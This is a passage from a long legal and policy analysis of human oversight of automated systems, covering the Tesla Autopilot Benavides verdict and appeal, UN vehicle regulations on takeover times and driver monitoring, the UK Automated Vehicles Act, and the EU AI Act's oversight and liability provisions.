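In February 2026, Bloom upheld the verdict. She ruled that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said Tesla had put a defective system on the road before it was safe. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858).

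Tesla and its supporters argue that the verdict will discourage carmakers from adding safety features. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups contend that the jury punished Tesla for offering one innovative technology without several others that most carmakers didn't offer either. This concern is reasonable for emergency braking, where a company could be held liable for limits that every competitor's system shared. It is less persuasive for lockouts, because Tesla could have made a driver wait longer before using Autopilot again without giving up any safety feature.

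The verdict could also leave carmakers unsure what to change because, according to Tesla, it does not show which of the plaintiffs' theories the jury accepted. Tesla argues that under the Eleventh Circuit's precedents, it should get a new trial if the evidence was insufficient for even one theory. The plaintiffs' weak case on emergency braking could therefore endanger a verdict that the jury may have based on driver monitoring.

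The punitive damages may be easier to challenge than the finding of fault. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that supports free enterprise, relies on a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla over the Delray Beach crash. That court found evidence that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry standards. The Foundation argues that punitive damages are also wrong where a company tried to reduce the risk or someone else was mainly at fault. But according to WSHB, Bloom had let the jury consider them because of the combination of Tesla's marketing, design choices and warnings. Tesla responds that the plaintiffs' main arguments for punitive damages, including one based on Musk's statements, failed at trial and left only the theory that the Florida court had rejected.

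The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also back Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that if the finding of fault survives, they want the court to remove the punitive damages or at least cut them to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Tesla says Florida's cap on punitive damages requires that cut. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it would be $387 million, well above the jury's punitive award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages in this case to its share of the compensatory damages.

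| If the appeal court… | Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| Upholds the whole award | $242.6 million |
| Caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Limits punitive damages to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| Removes punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| Rules that Tesla was not liable | Nothing |

Tesla has separately argued that the compensatory damages were excessive and that its share should be no more than $23 million.

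The plaintiffs also told the jury that Tesla had tried to cover up the car's crash data. Tesla said in its August 2025 motion that Bloom had found no bad faith, and that the accusation had nevertheless turned the jury against it. Electrek reports that in October she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The sanctions make it harder for Tesla to dismiss the issue as a distraction, but they don't settle whether the jury should have heard about it when deciding if the car was defective.

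The appeal was still pending after the business groups filed their brief on July 9, 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). A bill to limit carmakers' liability for such systems died in a Florida Senate committee in March 2026.

### Why other juries blamed only the driver

Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, who was injured when her Model S swerved into a curb on a city street. Jurors said afterward that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself. In October, a Riverside County jury rejected claims over a crash in which a Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing its driver, Micah Lee. Lee had been drinking, and Tesla disputed whether Autopilot was on.

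A jury divides fault only if it first finds the company liable, and neither jury found Tesla liable. In Hsu's case, the plaintiff had agreed to supervise the car, while Benavides and Angulo had made no such agreement and never saw Tesla's warnings. Marquette University emphasizes this difference, but it can't fully explain the different verdicts, because the jury in Lee's case also rejected the claims of two passengers who were seriously injured in his car.

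The theory of the case probably also mattered. The Riverside plaintiffs said that Autopilot had malfunctioned and steered the car off the road, so their case depended largely on the jury believing that. The Key Largo plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have expected drivers to stop paying attention, which did not require proving a malfunction. McGee's strikeouts supported this argument. The plaintiffs could also cite NHTSA's criticism of Autopilot's controls, which the agency published after both California verdicts.

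Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could decide them. In 2024 it settled with Walter Huang's family over the Mountain View crash on the eve of trial. Since the Benavides verdict, it has settled at least two more suits over deaths in 2023:

- In June 2026, it settled a suit over a pedestrian killed in Arizona by a car using Full Self-Driving, as Chen (2026), in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, reported. The crash had helped prompt a federal defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).
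- By early September, it had settled a suit over a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck in California, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. The crash killed the driver and seriously injured his brother.

The fire-truck case could have tested Tesla's marketing more directly than Benavides did. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the judge let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead and called the name "Autopilot" misleading. Bystanders may get more sympathy from a jury, but a driver or the driver's family is better placed to argue that the driver relied on what Tesla said. Tesla settled the case on confidential terms, so no jury decided Tesla's share of the fault.

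A case from Katy, Texas, could be the next to divide fault between Tesla and a driver. The family of the woman killed in her home there sued both in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Tesla will probably have a better argument about the accelerator than it had in the Key Largo case, because the Katy driver pressed it all the way down.

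## Vehicle rules that say when a human must take over

Vehicle rules define a supervising human's duties before any crash for a court to judge, sometimes with time limits in seconds. The rules differ most on whether the human must watch the road the whole time or only respond when the car signals them to take over.

UN Regulations 157 and 171 come from a forum in Geneva whose rules apply in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the US. The two regulations govern what the car must do, while the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also covers who is to blame.

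| | UN Regulation 157 | UN Regulation 171 | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's task | Respond to a takeover request | Watch the road throughout | Respond to a takeover request |
| Time to respond | Normally at least 10 seconds | None guaranteed | Left to more detailed requirements |
| Who handles a sudden emergency | The system | The driver, with emergency braking as a backup | The system |
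| Who answers for the driving | National law decides | The driver | A company, until the time to respond runs out |

### Regulation 157: ten seconds to respond

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system. The system can drive at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. While it drives, the person in the driver's seat can do something else, such as watch a film on the car's screen.

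When the driver must take over, the system issues a "transition demand", a visual warning with a sound or vibration. If the reason is foreseeable, such as a highway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. If the reason is unexpected, such as roadworks or bad weather, the demand must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime. Any film playing on the car's screen stops immediately, and the warning must become stronger within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car brings itself to a safe stop, normally starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand.

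At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds. It then needs 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², the hardest braking normally intended for a safe stop under the regulation. Unless it slows down earlier, the car must therefore signal the driver to take over at least 524 metres before the exit.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the experiments described earlier. But those experiments timed the driver's first action, and someone who has been watching a film may need longer to understand the traffic. The regulation partly allows for this. If a driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the system hands over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

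The driver also has to stay available. The system checks that the driver is in the seat and wearing a seat belt. It must also have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver could take over, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise, it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep just after giving both signs could therefore sleep for 55 seconds before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost 2 km in that time. This is acceptable only because the system is supposed to drive safely without the driver.

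Some emergencies are too sudden for a handover. If avoiding a collision takes braking at 5 m/s² or more, Regulation 157 requires the system itself to act, braking as hard as the car can if necessary. Uber's test car relied on the operator in such emergencies. The regulation also requires the system to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle at any speed it operates at, which Ford's cruise control could not do above 65 mph. The system may weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, such as fully pressing the accelerator while heading toward a house.

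The regulation doesn't require the system to prevent every collision. For example, when the car is traveling at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, but above that speed it only has to reduce the chance of hitting them. A severe failure of the car or the system can trigger a safe stop at once, without first giving the driver 10 seconds to take over.

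A safe stop is hard to do well on a fast road. The rules allow a system to drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a safe stop, so it should often be able to reach the hard shoulder. But some roads have no shoulder, and traffic may block the way. The car may then stop in its own lane with its hazard lights flashing, where another car could hit it, as happened to the stopped cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Changing lanes is also risky, because during a safe stop the rules let the car cut in closely enough to make a vehicle behind it brake at 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² for an ordinary lane change.

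The regulation sets the earliest time at which the car may begin to stop but apparently no general deadline, so a carmaker could let the car drive on until it reached a better place to stop. That makes sense if the driver has fallen asleep and the system is working properly, but not if the system's sensors are failing.

### Regulation 171: watching throughout

Level 2 systems come under a different rule, *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), under which there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility" while the system is on.

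Regulation 171 is stricter than the rule it will eventually replace. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) explains that systems under the older rule checked only whether drivers held the wheel. They could wait 15 seconds before the first warning and about a minute before switching off. Under Regulation 171, the first hands-off warning comes after 5 seconds, or up to 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A sound or vibration must follow within another 10 seconds.

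The system must also track the driver's eyes. The table gives the latest time for each step if the driver looks away and doesn't look back. The hands-free column comes from later amendments.

| Step | Hands on the wheel | Hands-free at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to look at the road | 5 s | 3.5 s |
| Stronger warning | 8 s | 6.5 s |
| Instruction to take control | 13 s | 11.5 s |
| Car begins a safe stop | 18 s | 16.5 s |

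These limits control how long a driver can be inattentive, but they don't guarantee any time to react to a hazard. The regulation requires the car's own actions, such as a lane change or a loss of steering support, to leave the driver time to intervene. It can't guarantee that time when the system fails to detect an obstacle, because the time available then depends on the road and the speed. As a backup, the car must have automatic emergency braking, and the driver assistance must not switch it off.

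The hands-free amendments became binding on September 26, 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). The Geneva forum hosted by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) had adopted UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) with some changes. The proposal allows hands-free driving only on highways and at up to 130 km/h. It limits looking away in this mode to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, rising steadily to 5 seconds at 60 km/h.

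The proposal also makes lockouts stricter. If the car begins a safe stop because the driver isn't responding, or gives three of the stronger warnings within 30 minutes, the system must switch off for at least 30 minutes of running time. A driver could not clear the lockout by shifting into park and back, as George McGee did before the Key Largo crash.

### The San Antonio glances under Regulation 171

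The San Antonio driver got no warning in the last 5 seconds because none of his looks at the screen lasted longer than 1.6 seconds. A system that met the original Regulation 171 might not have warned him either. Under that regulation, as in Ford's system, a forward glance of 0.2 seconds can restart a 5-second count. Carmakers must have some strategy for repeated short looks away, but the regulation doesn't specify how many looks should trigger a warning, so whether he got one might have depended on how strict the carmaker's strategy was.

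The amended version probably would have. At his speed of about 120 km/h, the hands-free limit is 3.7 seconds, still more than twice his longest look. But the proposal adds a rule for drivers who have just been warned. If they look back at the road and within 2 seconds look away again for at least a second, the system must warn them again immediately.

The driver had received a warning 8 seconds before impact, probably looked up about 2 seconds later, and was looking at the screen again by 5 seconds before impact. Another warning would therefore have been due at least 4 seconds before impact, when he still had 1.9 seconds to start braking. A quick driver could have stopped, and a slower one would have hit the Honda at a lower speed. The 3.7-second limit would also have triggered the previous warning about 1.3 seconds earlier.

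This result depends on his having just had a warning. The same glances without one would leave the decision to the carmaker's own strategy.

The proposed amendments also require a warning if a driver's gaze stays fixed for a long time, but they don't define how long. Such a warning might have helped in Philadelphia, where the driver apparently held a phone in their line of sight to the road.

### Objections to the vigilance rule

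Before the vote on Regulation 171, Mütze, who works for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), argued that 5 seconds was too long to let drivers look away. He cited a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's separate rules for distraction warnings set a limit of 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, with an extra 1.5 seconds in exceptional cases. He wanted Regulation 171 to set the limit at 3.5 seconds, or preferably 2.

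A 2-second limit would fit the crash evidence better, but it would produce many more warnings. Some drivers would probably learn to silence them with quick glances, as Tesla drivers learned to do by nudging the wheel. A shorter limit would therefore need a stricter rule on what counts as looking back at the road.

A limit on how long drivers may look away from the road can't help a driver who is watching the road but not reacting, as was the case for nearly all of those who crashed on Volvo's test track. The regulation acknowledges that monitoring systems can't directly detect when a driver's mind is wandering. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), Mütze called it "a recipe for disaster" to ask people to monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second.

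The rules are nevertheless moving toward more automation. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed further amendments that, according to ETSC, would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-free on motorways and with hands on the wheel elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but worried that the system might come too close to automated driving. China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The drafting group's chair replied that each new series of amendments added uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. That doesn't answer China's request, since evidence that a rule works matters more when regulators are about to extend it.

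GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* describes another 2026 proposal, which would allow hands-free driving on "highway-like" roads. These roads have separated traffic and no intersections but don't ban pedestrians or cyclists. The car would have to prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel at least 7 seconds before such a road ended. That would give the driver time to prepare for the change of road, but the driver would get no such warning about a cyclist the system had missed.

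### Tesla's approval in Europe

In April 2026 the Netherlands became the first European country to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must stay attentive and remain fully responsible, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

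ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that a single national approval could lead to hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across the EU. The 2025 amendments to Regulation 171 allow hands-off driving only on highways, so the approval presumably relies partly on an exemption.

The Dutch approval is provisional, but other countries can recognize it. AUTO BILD's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?* reports that Tesla has clearance in seven EU countries. Finland recognized the approval on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

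As evidence for the approval, Tesla gave the Dutch regulator, RDW, its own published safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW denied that Tesla had given it misleading data.

Afonso (2026) reported in November, in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, that the software could also exceed speed limits by up to 50 percent until RDW approved Tesla's request to cut this to 10 percent. The change gives drivers more time to act. On a 50 km/h street, a driver who can see a hazard 40 metres away has 2.0 seconds to start full braking if the car is travelling at the limit, 1.7 seconds at 10 percent over, and 0.6 seconds at 50 percent over.

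### The UK Act: immunity until the time runs out

The UN rules largely leave the driver's legal liability to each country. A driver could therefore watch a film on the screen of a car that meets Regulation 157 and still be responsible for a crash under national law.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorize a car as self-driving if it can travel "safely and legally" in specified places and conditions without a human controlling it. A person in position to take control while the car drives itself is the "user-in-charge" and commits no offence arising from how the car is driven, such as speeding or running a red light.

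SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that every authorized car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. This arrangement removes the user's liability for a fault they had no duty to notice, but it doesn't automatically make the company guilty of the offence the user would otherwise have committed.

The user-in-charge must still respond to a transition demand, which *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), from the UK transport safety group PACTS, defines as a timed demand to take control. Under the Act's provisions on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the immunity ends when that time runs out, so someone who sleeps through the demand can be liable for what the car does afterward. Whether this is fair depends on how much time the authorization requirements allow and whether the car can still stop safely.

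The immunity was not in force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law in May 2024, and the Act's official text still marks some provisions as not yet in force. In May 2026, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* still referred to the list of self-driving vehicles under an earlier law.

The wording of the immunity largely prevents drivers from abusing it by switching the system on just before a crash they have caused. It protects only someone who was the user-in-charge at the time of the act that would be the offence, so a driver could still be prosecuted for dangerous driving a few seconds before the system came on. Prosecutors would need to know exactly when that happened, and in cars that meet Regulation 157, the system can start only if a device that records this is working. The immunity also does not cover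 the driver's condition or qualifications, so it would not excuse someone for being drunk.

A late handover is harder to judge. If the car creates a danger and the user then takes over, the user is still immune for the result unless they drove worse than a careful and competent driver would have "in the circumstances". A court would have to decide how well such a driver could steer two seconds after looking up from a film. Vasquez's lawyers raised a similar problem about the standard for judging her.

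The Act may also discourage helpful interventions. A user who sees that the car is about to hit someone is immune if they do nothing, but if they grab the wheel, a court can judge how they drove. Most people would probably try to prevent the crash anyway, but a cautious user who isn't sure the car has made a mistake has a legal reason to wait for the signal.

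## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. The same duty applies to systems as different as hiring software and medical devices. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch and, unlike the UN vehicle rules, no time limits.

The current text includes changes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 or of Article 26, which covers organizations that use these systems. But it postponed both, so neither is binding yet.

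### Why the duty mostly leaves out cars

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk under that annex if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment.

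The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, companies can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

Vehicles are listed separately, in Section B of Annex I, which covers products that follow their own approval laws. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies only a few provisions of the Act to high-risk AI in those products, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules under vehicle law. This obligation is weak because the Commission could consider human oversight and decide that the existing vehicle rules are good enough.

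The Omnibus also moved machinery into Section B, but it obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. For cars, the Omnibus has only a statement in its preamble that vehicle law and similar laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

The crashes therefore provide evidence about Article 14 by analogy. Article 26 would not cover a private driver in any case, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Uber's test program is the closest match, because the company developed the system and employed the person supervising it.

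One new provision, Article 60a, does apply to test cars. It allows member states to permit real-world tests of high-risk AI in vehicles. A state that does so must require governance and accountability arrangements and, unlike Arizona with Uber, a test plan agreed with a public authority.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". A review before launch is therefore not enough. Because the paragraph concerns design, it requires a provider to make effective oversight possible but not to show that anyone carried it out.

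The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they arise from intended use or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior. A driver who reads messages while the car steers would fit that definition.

The Act's definition of intended purpose covers promotional materials as well as instructions. If the Act applied to cars, a company that advertised its system as driving itself, as Tesla did in 2016, could not rely on the manual alone to show what the system was for.

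Paragraph 2 adds that oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider first to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and also to supply information and, where appropriate, training. Under that order of priority, Uber would have struggled to justify switching off Volvo's emergency braking on the grounds that an operator was watching the road.

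Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them in where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider of hiring software might build in a screen that shows the reasons for each score and leave the employer to limit how many files each reviewer handles.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the overseer to do. The table compares each item with a problem from the roads.

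| What the overseer must be able to do | A comparable problem in cars |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Ford's manual left out that its cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Volvo's test drivers knew they had to supervise, but 28 percent hit the obstacle |
| Interpret the output correctly | Some Tesla drivers did not realize that Autosteer had switched off |
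| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The Katy driver overrode the car and hit a house |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A car that stops in its lane may cause another crash |

The overseer needs these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Awareness of automation bias is probably the least useful of them, because knowing about a bias does little to remove it. A similar warning made no difference in the dashcam experiments.

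The power to stop a system also does little good without time to use it, and paragraph 4 doesn't mention time. Uber's test car had what amounts to a stop button, but its alert came too late for the operator to use it. A provider who treated paragraph 4 as a checklist could claim that such a button meets the requirement, and the only ground for objecting would be the word "effectively" in paragraph 1.

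The overseer's time margin is different for many office decisions because someone can reverse them. The margin lasts until the harm becomes hard to undo. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan on Monday can approve it on Thursday, but the margin might end when the applicant loses the house they wanted to buy. An AI agent that deletes files may leave the overseer no margin.

### Two people for a biometric match

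Paragraph 5, the strictest part of Article 14, applies to remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second person's check helps more when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 percent. But if half of each person's errors come from faces so alike that anyone would confirm them, and the rest are independent, both will confirm about 11 percent. If the second person just agrees with the first, both will confirm 20 percent. Requiring them to verify separately guards against copying but doesn't prevent the errors caused by lookalikes.

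The Act also requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result and to record when each use of the system began and ended. An investigator can therefore trace a mistaken match to the people who confirmed it, and might also find that they had been confirming matches faster than anyone could properly check them.

The two-person rule has a large exception. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of protection. Article 26 keeps a weaker safeguard, under which police who search recorded footage may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

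### What the deployer owes the overseer

Article 14 mostly addresses the design of AI systems, while Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Uber would arguably have met three of those four conditions. It trained and tested its operators, and they could take control whenever they chose. It fell short on support, because it left each operator alone in the car and rarely checked on them. The Act doesn't define "support", but in an office it could include enough time for each file and a manager who does not penalize reviewers for objecting.

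Deployers must also use the system according to the provider's instructions, although they may organize their own staff and resources as they choose. This gives the provider considerable influence over workload. If the instructions call for ten minutes per file, an employer who allows 2.4 minutes is probably in breach. If they don't mention time, a regulator would have to argue that 2.4 minutes is too little support. Providers have a commercial reason to leave the number out, because customers buy such software partly to save time.

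Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to cover the system's accuracy, limitations and oversight measures, and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could create a risk. A 65 mph limit like Ford's would almost certainly belong in the instructions.

After deployment, the deployer must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. An employer might well have to do this if it discovered that its reviewers were missing most discriminatory recommendations.

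The Omnibus weakened the more general training duty in Article 4, which had required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They must now "support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. This makes the stricter wording in Article 26 more important for high-risk systems.

Few of these provisions require a result.

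| Provision | What it requires | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | A design that people "can" effectively oversee | Possibility |
| Article 14(2) | Oversight that "shall aim" to reduce risk | Aim |
| Article 14(3) | Oversight measures, built in or left to the deployer | Measures |
| Article 14(4) | A system that enables the overseer to understand, override and stop it | Possibility |
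| Article 14(5) | No action on a biometric match until two people confirm it | Result |
| Article 26(1) | Appropriate measures to ensure use according to the instructions | Measures |
| Article 26(2) | Overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Result |
| Article 26(5) | Monitoring, and suspension if the system may present a risk | Action |

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer can have all of these and still miss an error. No law could sensibly require people to catch every error, but one could require the provider to measure how many they catch.

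### Postponed dates and unfinished guidance

Articles 14 and 26 will apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to AI in products under Annex I from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. In the Omnibus, the EU blamed the delay on late standards and guidance and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Its customers don't have to comply with Article 26 for that model either. A company could rush a system with poor oversight tools onto the market in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

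By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people as well as the Act does. It can then limit the Act's requirements for the products those laws cover, including human oversight under Article 14.

Official guidance has so far focused on which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, cover only classification. In them, the Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final classification guidelines by the end of the year. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already written a guide to human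 oversight, based on the 2024 text of the Act.

The technical standard may matter more than the guidelines. If a provider follows a harmonized standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the standard prEN 18229-1, which was still a draft in April 2026, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If the final version requires only a stop button and a paragraph about automation bias, many providers will do only that. A requirement to test oversight arrangements with real overseers would have far more effect.

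### Who pays if oversight fails

The Act's fines fall on organizations. Under Article 99 (*Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider that breaches its duties, including the duty to comply with Article 14, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a deployer that breaches Article 26. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a company with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. Each member state decides to what extent it will fine public bodies.

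An employee who oversees the system is neither a provider nor a deployer, because the employer uses the system under its own authority. The Act therefore creates no fine for an employee who approves a bad decision. A self-employed person who uses a high-risk system professionally could be both deployer and overseer, and could be fined as the deployer.

The employee can still face consequences under other law. The employer could dismiss them, a prosecutor could charge them if someone died, and in some countries an injured person could sue them. The AI Act gives overseers no immunity like that of a user-in-charge under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act. In a hospital equivalent of the Tempe crash, a patient might die after a doctor signed off a mistaken result from a high-risk diagnostic system. A regulator could fine the hospital, and prosecutors could still charge the doctor.

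When setting a fine, authorities must consider the organization's degree of responsibility, given the technical and organizational measures it had taken. A deployer will presumably cite its training records and say that the employee ignored the training. That argument should carry less weight if the deployer knew that its overseers routinely approved everything.

### Compensation after the AI Liability Directive

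Fines do not compensate victims, and in 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The faults it listed included a design that did not allow effective human oversight under Article 14. The Commission later withdrew the proposal, as *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of nominal oversight, notes.

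The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers part of the gap. It treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points to the directive's disclosure duties and its rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation. One presumption can help a claimant who would find proof excessively difficult because the technology is complex.

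The Directive also presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a claimant injured by a high-risk system could argue that its poor oversight tools breached such a requirement. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) describes research with a similar argument, that courts could treat a system as defective if it is hard for people to oversee.

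Unlike Article 14, the Directive covers cars directly. It also treats shared fault differently from the court in *Benavides*, where Tesla owed only its own share of the compensatory damages. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured bystander by showing that a third party, such as an inattentive driver, was partly or even mostly at fault. The manufacturer can try to recover part of the money from the driver, but the bystander doesn't have to pursue the driver. This gives carmakers a stronger reason to plan for inattentive drivers.

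The Directive does much less for people harmed by office decisions. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. If an employer rejected a woman because of a biased score, she would have to use discrimination law or ordinary national liability rules, without the help with evidence that the withdrawn proposal might have offered.

### What "effectively overseen" demands

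Scholars disagree about how much the word "effectively" adds. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not one who is merely present. This rules out an employee who watches a screen without the power to act. But the ability to override would not rule out much else on its own, since Uber's operator had it.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires more than Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A company can arguably satisfy Article 22 by making a person part of each decision, but the paper points out that this person could approve every decision without really monitoring anything. Someone who checks selected cases with enough time and information may provide better oversight than someone who approves every decision.

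That seems right, and it fits the fact that Claude Code users approve nearly every request. But the paper goes further and claims that an overseer is by definition not a necessary link in the normal chain of decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 14. Paragraph 4 mentions systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, and paragraph 5 forbids acting on a biometric match until two people confirm it. One possible reply is that the two-person check is an addition to oversight rather than part of it, since paragraph 5 uses the words "in addition".

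AI agents make the question harder because they can take many actions in the time a person needs to understand one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that Article 14 obliges providers to also design for oversight in advance if reacting to an agent's behavior is not effective enough. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than individual actions, which gives this argument some support. *AI Agents Under EU Law* contends that Article 14 requires a separate judgment about how closely to oversee each instance, and that no existing tool for controlling agents can make that judgment. Article 14 doesn't clearly go that far. It requires measures to suit the "context of use", which could mean the workplace and the task rather than each action.

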